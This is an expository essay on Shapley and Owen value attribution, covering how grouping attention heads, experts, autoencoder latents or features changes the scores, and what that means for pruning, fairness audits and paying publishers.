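Analysts can also divide credit among the parts of a model, for example to find out which attention heads a task relies on or which layers they can delete to make the model cheaper to run. A network has no obvious smallest part to credit. *Through the Looking Glass* (2026), which traces the outputs of transformers (the networks behind most language models) to individual channels, includes with all its figures the warning that "the unit is a choice".

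### Removing part of a network

To make a component a player, an analyst has to decide what replaces it when it is absent and how to score the altered network. Zeros are the simplest replacement, but they also change the statistics of the signal that later layers receive, so Ghorbani and Zou used each filter's average output instead. If a head outputs the same vector for every input, replacing that output with its average changes nothing, and the head is a null player. Using zeros for the same head may severely degrade the model's performance if later layers depend on the constant.

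*Circuit Fingerprints* (2026) treats a single head's query, key and value as three separate players. These signals determine where the head attends and what it copies. An absent player takes its signal from a contrasting prompt. *All for 1-Bit* (2026), a paper on compressing language models, treats layers as players, and an absent layer stays in the model in compressed form. A layer's score therefore measures the harm from compressing it, which can be slight even if the model can't work without that layer.

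### Neuron Shapley

Ghorbani and Zou estimated the scores of Inception-v3's filters by sampling. They stopped following an arrival order once so many filters were missing that the network no longer worked, and they spent most of their samples on filters that might belong in the top 100. Removing the ten highest-scoring filters cut accuracy from 74% to 38%, and removing the top 20 cut it to 8%. Removing 20 random filters made no difference.

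They also used the scores to repair models. In a network that classifies faces by gender, removing the filters with the most negative scores raised accuracy for Black women from 54.7% to 81.9%. In Inception-v3, removing 16 filters cut the success rate of an attack with altered images from nearly 100% to 0.1%, though accuracy on normal images fell from 74% to 67%. These repairs needed only a good list of filters to remove, so their success doesn't show whether the credit was divided correctly.

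Ghorbani and Zou put all the filters in one game. Playing a separate game for each layer while the other layers stay intact is simpler, but they object that it misses interactions between layers. In the box game, let the box A be a head in an early layer, and let the keys B1 and B2 be interchangeable heads in a later layer. Separate games give A 1, and B1 and B2 1/2 each. The total is 2 for an output of 1, because each layer gets full credit for an output that depends on both.

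### Experts and layers

Some language models contain many subnetworks called experts, and a router picks a few of them for each token. *Who Does What in Deep Learning?* (Dixit, Fakhar and colleagues, 2025) scored all 256 experts of one such model, Mixtral 8x7B, in a single game. Sampling 1,000 arrival orders took just under nine days on one GPU.

They then averaged the scores within each of the 32 layers and found that arithmetic relied heavily on the middle layers, while recalling capital cities relied most on the first and last. Each average is one eighth of the sum of the layer's Shapley values, so it may not match the score the layer would get as a single player. Averaging can also hide large differences between experts. One early layer had by far the highest average, almost entirely because of one expert. Removing that expert caused a 16% drop from an average accuracy of 87.8%, whereas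 removing the other seven had little effect.

On a set of school maths problems, removing the 70 lowest-scoring experts reduced accuracy by 14%, about as much as removing one high-scoring expert. Dixit and colleagues suggest that some experts are redundant, but acknowledge that this can't be determined from individual scores. An expert can score low because it does nothing useful or because another expert can do the same job.

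*SHAPE* (Zhang, 2026) defines a separate game for each layer and calculates the scores without removing any experts. The worth of a set of experts is how often the router picks exactly that set on 25 example problems. This takes little compute, but it measures how often the router selects experts together rather than their effect on the output. The scores still worked well for pruning. With 40% of its experts removed using these scores, Qwen3-30B-A3B averaged 81.3% over seven benchmarks, compared with 82.9% for the full model and 57.3% when the same number of experts was removed by frequency of use alone.

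Other researchers make whole layers the players. A model with 32 layers has more than four billion coalitions, so these researchers approximate the Shapley values. *Pruning as a Cooperative Game* (2026) trains a small network to predict how well the model would perform with any given set of layers. *Efficient Shapley Value-based Non-Uniform Pruning of Large Language Models* (2025) uses a sliding window over the layers. *Investigating Layer Importance in Large Language Models* (2024) samples combinations of nearby layers and removes at most four at a time, on the grounds that distant layers interact less.

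Like a coalition structure, these last two shortcuts leave out some coalitions. If five layers were interchangeable, removing at most four would always leave one in place, and all five would score zero.

### Ten heads in GPT-2

*The Representational Limit of Scalar Interactions* (Aghilar, Fidanza and colleagues, 2026) has the most useful data for studying groups of heads. The data cover ten attention heads from GPT-2 small, on a task in which the model completes sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". A coalition's worth is the *logit difference*, which is the right name's logit minus the wrong name's. An absent head outputs its average over sentences without this pattern. Ten heads have only 1,024 coalitions, and measuring all of them for five sets of prompts took about 21 minutes on one CPU.

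A head's effect varied greatly with which other heads were present. Head 9.6 (layer 9, head 6) raised the logit difference by 0.15 when it was the only one of the ten present, but lowered it by 1.21 alongside the least favorable combination of the others. Head 10.0 lowered the difference by 0.24 alone and raised it by 0.78 alongside the most favorable combination.

The choice of players also affected the results. Aghilar and colleagues repeated the analysis with 26 heads. With all other players absent, head 8.6 added 0.467 in the ten-head game but only 0.017 in the larger one. The network was the same, but 25 other heads were absent instead of nine.

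They report how much pairs of heads complement or replace each other, but not Shapley or Owen values. *A Game Theoretic Free Energy Analysis of Higher Order Synergy* (2026) does compute approximate Shapley values for heads, using only the dividends of single heads and pairs:

$$\phi_i=d(\{i\})+\tfrac12\sum_{j\neq i}d(\{i,j\})$$

This approximation makes grouping irrelevant by construction, because it discards the interactions among three or more heads.

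### Ways to group one network

The ten heads in GPT-2 can be grouped by layer or by role:

| Role | Heads | Groups by layer |
|---|---|---|
| Detect a repeated name | 3.0 | {3.0} |
| Attend to the previous word | 4.11 | {4.11} |
| Continue an earlier pattern | 5.5 | {5.5} |
| Steer away from the repeated name | 7.3, 7.9, 8.6, 8.10 | {7.3, 7.9}, {8.6, 8.10} |
| Copy the right name to the output | 9.6, 9.9, 10.0 | {9.6, 9.9}, {10.0} |

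Here each layer's group fits inside one role, so an analyst could use both groupings as a level structure. Among the 26 heads, however, the two groupings cross. For instance, layer 5 has three heads that continue earlier patterns and one that attends to the previous word.

Researchers can group attention heads by layer or by role. Layers are easy to identify, and engineers can delete a whole layer. Roles are closer to what a researcher wants to explain, but someone has to discover them first, and a head may have different roles in different tasks. A third option is to make smaller units the players and group them by head.

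*ProxySPEX* (2025) gives some idea of how grouping heads by layer would affect their scores. It measured interactions among heads in Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct on history questions and found that they became stronger in deeper layers, especially between heads in the same layer. Grouping by layer doesn't change how an interaction within one layer is divided among its heads, so scores can change only through interactions that involve more heads from one layer than from another.

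Players can also be too small to score reliably. *The Fragility of Reasoning-Importance Attribution for Pruning Language Models* (2026) scored neurons on two halves of a dataset and compared the rankings. The correlation was 0.06 for single neurons, 0.37 for groups of 30 and 0.78 for groups of 100. According to the paper, individual neurons duplicate or cancel each other, while whole heads are large enough to measure. These results are a good reason to group neurons, but they don't show which neurons belong together.

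### Pruning interchangeable heads

Suppose an engineer wants to prune the network with heads A, B1 and B2 and decides to remove every head that scores below 0.2:

| Grouping | A | B1 | B2 | Heads removed | Does the model still work? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | B1 and B2 | No |
| By layer: {A}, {B1, B2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | None | Yes |
| By circuit: {A, B1}, {B2} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | B2 | Yes |

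The circuit grouping gives the best result here because it removes the only head that the model doesn't need. But B2's attribution of zero doesn't mean B2 is useless, since it could replace B1.

The choice of circuit is also arbitrary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) calls an arrangement like B1 and B2 an OR gate, and proves that the smallest circuit that reproduces the model's behaviour needs only one branch of each such gate. A search could therefore just as well return {A, B2}, and B1 would then score zero. Pruning the model to one circuit deletes B2 and pruning it to the other deletes B1, so combining the deletions would stop the model from working.

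A single circuit grouping can cause the same failure. Add a head C to the early layer, and suppose the task needs A, C and at least one of B1 and B2:

| Grouping | A | C | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 5/12 | 5/12 | 1/12 | 1/12 |
| By layer: {A, C}, {B1, B2} | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| By circuit: {A, B1}, {C, B2} | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | 0 |

Under the circuit grouping, B1 and B2 each score zero, even though removing both breaks the model. The scores don't reflect this because every coalition in the calculation that contains A and C also contains B1 or B2. The layer grouping errs in the opposite direction by scoring the two spare heads as highly as the two indispensable ones.

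An engineer can avoid these failures by removing one head at a time and recalculating the scores after each removal. Once B2 is gone, B1 is indispensable, and its score rises to 1/2 in the three-head network under any grouping. Recalculating takes more computation, which is an obstacle when one set of scores takes nine days.

### Learned features and feature splitting

Heads and neurons often do several jobs at once, so many researchers prefer units learned from the network's activity. A *sparse autoencoder* is a small network that rewrites a layer's activations as a combination of many *latents*, only a few of which are active at a time. Ideally, each latent stands for one recognisable feature, such as praise. A latent can combine the output of many heads, so latents are a different set of players that cannot be obtained by grouping heads.

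*MinShap* (2026) shows how to score a coalition $S$ of latents:

$$f_S(x)=g\bigl(D(M_S\,E(h(x)))\bigr)$$

Here $h(x)$ is the layer's activations, $E$ turns them into latents, $M_S$ sets every latent outside $S$ to zero, $D$ turns the result back into activations, and $g$ is the rest of the model. *MinShap* treats the latents as approximately additive, which would make grouping unimportant. The decoder $D$ adds up the latents' contributions, but $g$ usually contains several non-linear layers, so the output can depend on three or more latents jointly.

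Xie and Al-Moubayed (2026), in *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method*, applied SHAP to 32,768 latents from GPT-2 small. They explained the output of a *probe*, a separate classifier they trained on the latents to recognise positive film reviews. One of their probes was linear, so its game is additive and every grouping gives the same scores. But these scores describe a latent's effect on the probe, which may differ from its effect on GPT-2. They increased 116 of the latents one at a time and measured how much GPT-2's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The size of the change had a correlation of only 0.26 with the size of the SHAP score, and its direction had no significant correlation with the score's sign.

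The list of latents depends on the autoencoder's size. A larger autoencoder often replaces a latent with several narrower ones, which researchers call *feature splitting*. *Towards Principled Evaluations of Sparse Autoencoders for Interpretability and Control* (2024) found that a single yes-or-no property of a sentence was spread over ten or more latents, each active for a different small set of sentences. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (2025), Leask, Bussmann and colleagues found that latents in larger autoencoders often break down into combinations of latents from smaller ones. They advise researchers either to look for better units or to choose the size that suits the task. *C2R* (2026) treats splitting as a defect and proposes a change to training that reduces it.

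The effect on the scores depends on how the new latents behave. Suppose a task needs component A and one latent, so each gets 1/2. A larger autoencoder then splits the latent into ten, and the worth is the model's average success over many sentences:

| Behaviour of the ten latents | A, ungrouped | Sum of the ten, ungrouped | The ten as one group |
|---|---|---|---|
| A different one is active for each tenth of the sentences | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
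| All are active, and any one is enough | 10/11 | 1/11 | 1/2 |
| All are active, and the model needs every one | 1/11 | 10/11 | 1/2 |

The model is the same in every row. Grouping the ten latents restores the original score, but the analyst has to know that they came from one feature. The first row is closest to the splitting in the 2024 paper. The total doesn't change, but each latent now scores only 1/20, so an analyst who lists the highest-scoring latents could miss the feature.

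### A comparison that is still missing

No published study appears to have compared coalition structures on the components of one network. *Matryoshka attribution* (2026) comes close, because it scores several lists of units, including heads, neurons and latents, on the same tasks, but it doesn't compute Shapley or Owen values. Zhang compares ways of choosing experts, such as a single ranking for the whole model or a fixed number per layer, but uses the same scores for each.

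The ten heads in GPT-2 would be a good first test case. From the 1,024 worths that Aghilar and colleagues measured, a researcher could calculate the exact Shapley values and the exact Owen values by layer and by role, without running the model again. The researcher could then check whether the scores change more between groupings than between the five sets of prompts. Random partitions would be a useful control. There are 3,150 partitions with the same group sizes as the layers and 4,200 with the same sizes as the roles, few enough to try them all. The worths also include the model's performance after removing the lowest-scoring heads under each grouping.

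Repeating the measurements with zeros instead of average outputs would show whether the grouping or the replacement matters more. The 26-head version would be a stronger test, because its groupings by layer and by role cut across each other. It has 67 million coalitions, but exact Owen values need only 73,728 of them for the layers and 7,680 for the roles. At the speed of the original experiment, the layer calculation would take about five hours for each set of prompts.

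## Which choices are normative and which are technical

Every attribution depends on several decisions, such as how many arrival orders to sample, what replaces an absent feature, and whether to group attention heads by layer or by role. When two analysts disagree about one of these, they may be able to settle it with more computation, an experiment on the model, or a clearer idea of what the scores are for. Some disagreements remain even then, because they are about which players deserve equal treatment.

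### Four kinds of choice

| Kind of choice | What settles it | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Estimation | More computation | Number of sampled orders, PartitionExplainer's budget |
| Facts about the model | Experiments on interactions | Whether one head can replace another |
| The question being asked | The user's purpose | Marginal or conditional explanation, probability or log-odds scale |
| Standing | No measurement | Whether two keys have one claim or two |

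If two analysts would get the same number with unlimited computing power, they disagree only about estimation. *First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* (2026) addresses this kind of problem. It takes a weighted average of marginal contributions as the target and studies how to estimate it.

Some choices look like estimation details but change the question that an attribution answers. *Problems with Shapley-value-based explanations as feature importance measures* (Kumar, Venkatasubramanian and colleagues, 2020) compares the worth functions that popular methods are meant to use with the ones they compute. KernelSHAP, a sampling method, is meant to use replacement values that fit the features present. In practice, it assumes that features are independent and draws the replacements without regard to the features present. If the features are correlated,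 a larger sample brings the scores closer to the marginal explanation, which answers a different question from the conditional one.

Experiments can show whether a model has interactions that a grouping would split unevenly. If it has none, every partition gives the same scores, so the analysts don't need to agree on one. If it has some, experiments can show how much the scores change between partitions, but they can't determine which partition to use. The results also hold for only one worth function at a time. The logistic regression with three warning signs had no interactions on the log-odds scale but a strong three-way interaction on the probability scale, so the analysts have to agree on which scale to explain before they test for interactions.

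Kumar and colleagues describe a dispute over whether to credit features that a model ignores but that help to predict the ones it uses. Either answer can be right, depending on what the person wants to know. An auditor looking for redlining, where a neighbourhood serves as a stand-in for race, may want such features to receive credit, while a programmer who wants to know which inputs change the output does not want them to.

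A purpose can also rule out the Shapley value. In another of Kumar and colleagues' examples, a model's only feature is $x$, which has mean 0 and variance 1 in the population, and the score is $2-(x-1)^2$. A person with $x=1$ has the highest possible score, 2, while the average score is 0, so the feature's Shapley value is +2. If that person raises $x$ because the value is positive, their score will fall.

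When analysts agree on the worth of every coalition and on what they want to know but still report different attributions, their remaining disagreement is about standing.

### Three totals for the same two keys

In the game with box A and keys B1 and B2, there are eight coalitions and nobody disputes their worths. The keys together still receive 1/3 if members count separately, 1/2 if groups count equally, and 2/3 if groups count in proportion to their size. The effect of adding more identical keys shows how different these principles are:

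| Number of keys | Members count separately | Groups count equally | Groups weighted by size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| 2 | 1/3 | 1/2 | 2/3 |
| 9 | 1/10 | 1/2 | 9/10 |

The 1/3 result assumes that every individual player has an equal claim, regardless of how the players are grouped. Each key is then in a weak position, because the other could replace it. The best objection is that adding spare copies changes the result. With nine keys, the box opens in the same circumstances as with one, yet the keys' total share falls to a tenth. *Reliable Explanations or Random Noise?* (2026) proposes an axiom under which the explanations of features that become redundant should collapse into one, and proves that Shapley values violate it in general.

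The value 1/2 rests on the principle that every group has an equal claim. He et al. state this as symmetry between unions, and it applies here because A and the keys are equally indispensable to each other. But the result then depends on where someone draws the group boundaries, which makes Lee et al.'s shell company attack possible.

The principle behind 2/3 is that each member adds a claim to the group's. *On Weighted Shapley Values* (Kalai and Samet, 1987) gives the example of two players, one representing a large constituency and the other a small one. If the two players received equal shares, the large constituency would get less per person than the small one.

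A formal argument also supports weighting by size, but here it counts against the figure of 2/3. Kalai and Samet distinguish *partners*, who are useless unless all of them are present, from *representatives*, any one of whom can do the job of all. Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga (2008), in *The axiomatic approach to three values in games with coalition structure*, report Kalai and Samet's result that if the members of each group are partners, their Shapley values add up to what the group gets under size weights. For the box that needs both keys, this total is 2/3. But the keys in the running example are representatives, and the corresponding result for representatives applies the size weights to the *dual* game, where a coalition's worth is what the full set would lose without it. This gives the keys 1/3. The best objection to 2/3 is therefore that it rewards the group for a spare member as if that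 member were necessary.

More data about the game would not decide among the three figures. Once the keys act as a unit, A and the keys are *mutually dependent*. *Symmetry, mutual dependence, and the weighted Shapley values* (Casajus, 2018) describes such players as only jointly productive, and attributes the difference between the Shapley value and its weighted versions to how they treat these players. Kalai and Samet write that "no recommendation of the weights is implied by the axioms". They suggest looking at bargaining ability, patience or past experience, none of which appears in the worth function. An arbitrator could ask people about these things, but a model's input features, such as a postcode, don't have them.

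### The argument from uniqueness

*First-Order Efficiency for Probabilistic Value Estimation via A Statistical Viewpoint* describes Shapley's axioms as "natural requirements on an attribution rule", and many papers on attribution say something similar. It is a short step from there to calling the scores objective. Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. An attribution should satisfy efficiency, symmetry, additivity and the null player condition.
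2. For a fixed player list and worth function, only the Shapley value satisfies them.
3. The situation itself fixes the player list and the worth function.
4. If nothing remains to choose, the scores are objective.

The second premise is a theorem, and it can settle whether a choice is only a convention. *Fair feature attribution for multi-output prediction* (2026) proves that Shapley's axioms, extended to models with several outputs, require scoring each output separately. An analyst who accepts these axioms therefore has no choice on that point, whatever the list of features.

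The first premise is disputable. *Nonlinear Axiomatic Attribution for Cooperative Games* (2026) relaxes additivity and efficiency, and *ESENSC* (2026) supports a faster alternative to SHAP with its own axioms. Kumar and colleagues quote a game theory textbook that calls additivity "mathematically convenient" and less innocuous than the other axioms. They also show that, without additivity, a rule could divide the output equally among all players except null players, which would give A, B1 and B2 a third each. In a linear model, such a rule would give the strongest and weakest relevant features the same score, so additivity is useful there.

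Kumar and colleagues object that the Shapley value is just as uninformative for a model that multiplies independent features with mean zero. If two such features have the values 1 and 10, each gets an attribution of 5. The objection seems weaker than they suggest, because setting either feature to its average reduces the output to zero.

The fourth premise is reasonable enough, which leaves the third to examine. The worth function depends on the question, so a clear purpose may determine it. *Shapley values for feature selection* (2021) treats the Shapley value as unique only after someone has chosen the worth function and formulated the game. The player list is harder to justify by purpose alone. A table's columns record only how somebody decided to store the data, though they make the player list look like part of it. Kumar and colleagues add a feature C that always equals B and train a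 model on A, B and C. They then rewrite the model so that it uses only A and B, without changing any prediction on real data. If A and B are useful only together, A's conditional Shapley value is 2/3 for the original model and 1/2 for the rewritten one.

Always using the smallest available units does not remove the choice, because documents and autoencoder latents have no obvious smallest unit, and small units count every copy as a separate player. The opposite policy, merging redundant features before calculating anything, requires a similarity threshold for near-copies, and the keys' total jumps from about 1/3 to 1/2 when their similarity crosses it. Either policy can be sensible, but the situation does not determine which one to use, so the third premise fails for the player list.

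### Ignorance about the groups

A defender of ungrouped scores might reply that someone who doesn't know the right grouping should favour none. Casajus proved that Owen values average to the Shapley value under any symmetric distribution over partitions, which seems to support this view. The paper's title, *The Shapley Value, the Owen Value, and the Veil of Ignorance*, refers to the philosopher John Rawls's idea of choosing fair rules without knowing one's own place in society, though here the unknown is the partition.

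In the box game, the keys' totals under the three possible pairings average to 1/3:

| Groups | A | B1 | B2 | Keys' total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {A}, {B1, B2} | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 | 1/2 |
| {A, B1}, {B2} | 3/4 | 1/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| {A, B2}, {B1} | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Average | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/3 |

*On the relationship between Shapley and Owen values* (López and Saboya, 2009) shows that averaging Owen values over all partitions with the same group sizes, as the table does, gives the Shapley values. The two remaining partitions, with everyone separate or everyone together, give the Shapley values directly. The probability of each pattern of group sizes therefore doesn't affect the overall average.

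The result gives the Shapley value less independent support than it seems to. The Owen value already satisfies efficiency, additivity and the null player condition. Averaging it over a distribution that treats all players alike restores full symmetry, and by Shapley's theorem only one rule has all four properties. Other grouped rules with the same three properties also average to the Shapley value, as long as they ignore the players' names. One of the size-weighted rules that Gómez-Rúa and Vidal-Puga study, due to Levy and McLean, gives the keys a combined 2/3, 1/6 and 1/6 under the three pairings, which again average to 1/3. The 1/3 therefore comes from using a distribution that treats players alike, and does not depend on whether larger groups deserve more.

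Efficiency also matters. Casajus notes in the paper's abstract that similar extensions of the Banzhaf value lack the property. In the box game, the grouped Banzhaf value gives the same scores as the Owen value under every pairing, so A's average is again 2/3, but A's ungrouped Banzhaf value is 3/4.

An even-handed distribution over partitions also requires a list of players, and ignorance about the grouping doesn't determine that list. If the keys are on a ring and the analyst enters them as one player, the only partitions are A and the ring apart or together. Both give the ring 1/2, so someone equally ignorant about those groups would report 1/2 for the keys instead of 1/3.

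Analysts are seldom completely ignorant. Someone who is 80% sure that the keys belong together, and divides the remaining 20% between the other two pairings, should expect an Owen total of 0.45. Someone who can't assign probabilities at all could report the range from 1/4 to 1/2. The ungrouped value is one defensible response to ignorance, especially when an analyst needs a single number and has no reason to link any two players.

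### Axioms for players that claim nothing

It is unclear why conditions for dividing a product fairly among the people who made it should apply to features, which have no interest in their shares. *Feature Importance* (2023) questions why the importance of a feature should depend on all possible submodels, why it should be additive when features interact, and what a Shapley value of 7.2 means. The value is an average change over the orders in which features arrive, but few users want to know that average. *A Principled Approach for Defining and Comparing Variable Importance Measures* (2025) also objects that the number doesn't correspond to anything tangible, such as a share of explained variance.

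*Shapley values for feature selection* uses toy examples to argue that the axioms can work against feature selection. Suppose a table records income twice, in dollars and in euros. Either column is worth 60 points of predictive performance, the second adds nothing to the first, and a third feature always adds 25. The Shapley values are 30, 30 and 25. Keeping the two highest-scoring features gives 60 points, whereas keeping one income column and the third feature would give 85. The symmetry axiom requires equal values for the two income columns, which is fair but doesn't help with choosing features.

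The axioms also do not fully describe what people consider fair among themselves. De Clippel and Rozen (2020), in *Fairness through the Lens of Cooperative Game Theory*, asked impartial participants to divide money among three others after showing them what each subset could earn. On average, the choices fitted symmetry and additivity but clearly violated the null player condition. A weighted average of the Shapley value (about 37%) and an equal split (about 63%) described them well. Under that weighting, a person who added nothing to any group would still get about a fifth of the money.

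The mixture also depended on the context. The weight on the Shapley value was about 1.5 times as large in hypothetical cases about musicians as in the main experiment. In one of de Clippel and Rozen's examples, a trio of musicians can earn $900. Musicians 1 and 2 could earn $800 as a duo, 1 and 3 could earn $600, and 2 and 3 could earn $400. The Shapley value divides the $900 into $400, $300 and $200, while the weight found in the musician cases would mean roughly $355, $300 and $245. The null player condition seems more compelling for a marginal explanation of a model than for a division of money, because giving money to somebody who contributed nothing may be generous, but giving credit to a column that the model never reads is misleading.

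This suggests that the axioms are better defended as consistency conditions on a description. Efficiency makes the scores add up to the quantity they describe. Symmetry prevents the names of the features from affecting the scores, and the null player condition prevents the scores from showing an influence that is absent from the worth function. Additivity keeps the scores of an ensemble consistent with those of its members. None of these conditions requires anybody to have a claim. Sarpong and Commey also point out that many axioms from a separate tradition, which began with explanations of neural networks, have direct counterparts in game theory.

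Consistency with the worth function is only useful if the worth function measures what the reader cares about. Huang and Marques-Silva criticised Shapley explanations for failing to track whether a feature is *relevant*, meaning that it belongs to some smallest set of feature values that guarantees the prediction. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) argues that even if attribution and relevance measure different things, the scores would still mislead people, since advocates had promised that a feature with no influence would get a contribution of 0. *Towards trustable SHAP scores* changes the definition of SHAP scores, which removes some known limitations with a negligible loss of performance. This suggests that at least part of the problem lay in the choice of game, which the axioms were not meant to settle.

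Consistency also doesn't explain why joint effects need dividing. Kumar and colleagues borrow an example about beetles that grow long wings at certain temperatures if they have either of two mutations. This is the box game, with temperature as the box and the mutations as keys. People prefer to explain the wings by the temperature, because neither mutation was necessary. The Shapley value gives temperature the most credit, 2/3, but it also has to give each mutation 1/6 so that the total is 1. Reporting dividends would avoid the division, and with it the question of standing, but readers would get a list of interactions instead of one number per feature.

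For features, choosing between 1/3 and 1/2 isn't unfair to any of them, so the analyst can use whichever convention suits the question, provided that readers know which one it is. Those readers may have a great deal at stake. Kumar and colleagues imagine two fairness audits of the same model, where B is a sensitive feature and C is a harmless one that matches it perfectly. With the numbers of the box game, an audit that flags any sensitive feature scoring above 0.3 would flag B only if C isn't on the list of features.

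### Publishers who are paid

Data owners do have claims, and the choice of rule affects their income. In *Paying for Information, Not for Clicks*, Mobius, Braghieri and colleagues (2026) propose a market that pays publishers when an AI system uses their reporting in an answer, and they compare three rules. To see how the rules differ, suppose an answer uses two facts. Only publisher A reported the first, while publisher B1 reported the second and publisher B2 repeated it later.

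| Rule | A | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal sharing of each fact | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Payment to the first publisher of each fact | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| Payment for completing the answer | 2/3 | 1/6 | 1/6 |

The last row's rule gives an incomplete answer no value, so it produces the box game again. Each row gives the Shapley values of a different game, so the uniqueness of the Shapley value within a game is no reason to prefer one row over another. In the second row's game, repeating a fact adds nothing to any coalition, which makes B2 a null player. This rule is a way to reward original reporting. Mobius and colleagues acknowledge that it isn't literally true, since B2 could still inform a reader when B1 is unavailable.

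In a test of the rules on 1,974 answers to searches about the war between the United States and Iran, established outlets with large newsrooms would get 41.87% of the money under equal sharing and 46.3% to 49.6% under first publication. Other publishers would lose 8% to 13% of their income from the market if it switched from equal sharing to paying for first publication.

All four kinds of choice occur in this market. The completion rule has no simple formula, so Mobius and colleagues estimate it by sampling orders. The range from 46.3% to 49.6% comes from different ways of handling missing publication times, and better records would settle it. The value of an incomplete answer depends on what the buyer wants. Whether the first publisher deserves more than those who repeat the fact is a question of standing, and Mobius and colleagues call it a normative choice. They also describe a uniformly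 random order as a veil of ignorance and say it implies that the market shouldn't reward anyone for being first, which a reporter who spent months on a story would be unlikely to consider neutral.

We can still measure how much a question of standing matters. When Mobius and colleagues compared only the articles retrieved for each search, 86.2% of the facts in the answers seemed to come from a single publisher, and the three rules agreed to within a percentage point. Across the whole collection, only 27.2% seemed to come from a single publisher and the average fact had 22.4 publishers, so the choice of rule mattered. The choice of players hardly mattered, since putting articles instead of publishers in random order moved only 0.14% of the money.

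## Which interpretability claims survive a change of grouping

People who read an explanation usually want a conclusion from it, such as that a model ignores ethnicity or that income counted against an applicant. Some of these conclusions hold under every coalition structure, and others hold only under the one the analyst happened to choose. To test them, keep the players and the worth function fixed and change only the partition. (Re-encoding a column, as Hwang and colleagues did with age, changes the game itself.)

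### Totals and zeros

The claim that the scores add up to the output still holds when the grouping changes, because the Owen value is efficient under every partition, as is the Winter value under every tree. But the claim is weak, since any list of numbers with the right total satisfies it.

The claim that a feature the model never uses gets zero attribution also survives a change of grouping, provided the analyst fills in absent features independently of the present ones. Such a feature adds nothing to any coalition, so its attribution stays zero whichever coalitions the grouping leaves out.

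A feature with a score of zero can still have an effect, because its effects can cancel. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, quote a study of cancer trials that made the common mistake of taking Shapley values near zero to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the survival results. Naudot and colleagues give a game in which a coalition is worth 1 if it is exactly {1} or exactly {2, 3}, and 0 otherwise. Each player changes the worth of some coalition, yet all three have a Shapley value of zero. The values are still zero after regrouping, because all the dividends in this game belong to single players or pairs.

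Grouping can also give a player a value of zero when there are no positive and negative contributions to cancel out. In the game with box A and keys B1 and B2, no player ever lowers the worth of a coalition, so a Shapley value of zero would prove that a player is null. An Owen value of zero would not prove this, because B2 gets zero under the grouping {A, B1}, {B2} even though it is not null.

### Rankings

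The claim that X matters more than Y can fail under regrouping even when X is at least as useful as Y in every situation. Suppose key B2 also produces 0.1 by itself. B2 then adds 0.1 more than B1 would to any coalition.

| Grouping | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| {A}, {B1, B2} | 0.25 | 0.35 |
| {A, B1}, {B2} | 0.25 | 0.10 |

B2 comes first in two rows and last in the third. The ranking of B1 and B2 is secure if they belong to the same group, or if each is a group of its own, because the Owen value then treats them symmetrically. An analyst who wants to rank two features should therefore at least avoid a partition that groups only one of them with other features.

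### Signs

"X pushed the prediction up" is no safer. Take four players, with a dividend of +1 for {i, j} and −1.2 for {i, k, l}. Player i always gets half of the first dividend, but its share of the second depends on the grouping:

| Grouping | Share of +1 | Share of −1.2 | Score of i |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (Shapley) | 0.5 | −0.4 | +0.1 |
| k and l together | 0.5 | −0.6 | −0.1 |
| i and k together | 0.5 | −0.3 | +0.2 |

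An analyst who groups k with l would report that i lowered the prediction. Both signs are correct, because i adds 1 when only j is present but lowers the output from 0 to −0.2 when all the others are present.

Naudot and colleagues consider the requirement that a player's score match the sign of the effect of removing that player from the full set. The Shapley and Owen values both meet it in games where every additional player raises the worth, but neither does in general. A simpler condition rules out reversals for a single player i. If adding i never lowers the output, i's score is an average of nonnegative numbers, so it can't be negative under any partition.

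### Audits and model comparisons

Naudot and colleagues warn that scores from different partitions are not directly comparable. This matters most when somebody tracks a score over time. If A scored 2/3 in last year's audit and 1/2 in this year's, the model may have changed, or the new auditor may have put the keys in one group. Auditors can avoid this by fixing the partition in advance.

Using the same partition for two models doesn't settle which one relies more on a feature. Suppose income contributes 5 points by itself in model P, while in model Q its only effect is through a three-way interaction with a dividend of 12 points. Without groups, income scores 5 in P and 4 in Q. If the auditor puts the other two features in one group for both models, income still scores 5 in P but scores 6 in Q, so Q now appears to rely on it more.

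Attribution is the wrong tool for many audits. *Null importance* (Raskutti, Sankaran and Ye, 2026) separates several meanings of "irrelevant". A feature may have no effect on the model's output, no statistical association with the outcome, no information beyond that in the other features, no value for prediction, or no causal effect. The paper shows that common fairness criteria correspond to different meanings. Demographic parity, for example, requires predictions to be independent of the protected attribute. A lender's model could ignore ethnicity, so that ethnicity scores zero under every partition, and still violate demographic parity by using postcode. The auditor can check for this by comparing approval rates between ethnic groups, which requires no coalition structure.

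### Reasons for refusing credit

A lender who must give a rejected applicant reasons needs a ranking of the features, or at least a short list. Suppose that in the six-feature credit model, income alone lowers an applicant's score by 1 point, and income, the amount requested and card balances have a joint dividend of −12 points.

| Feature | Grouped by purpose | Grouped by source |
|---|---|---|
| Income | −5 | −4 |
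| Amount requested | −4 | −3 |
| Card balances | −4 | −6 |

The main reason for the refusal is income under one grouping and card balances under the other. An applicant who acted on the letter would respond differently depending on which grouping the lender used, and the lender could defend either one.

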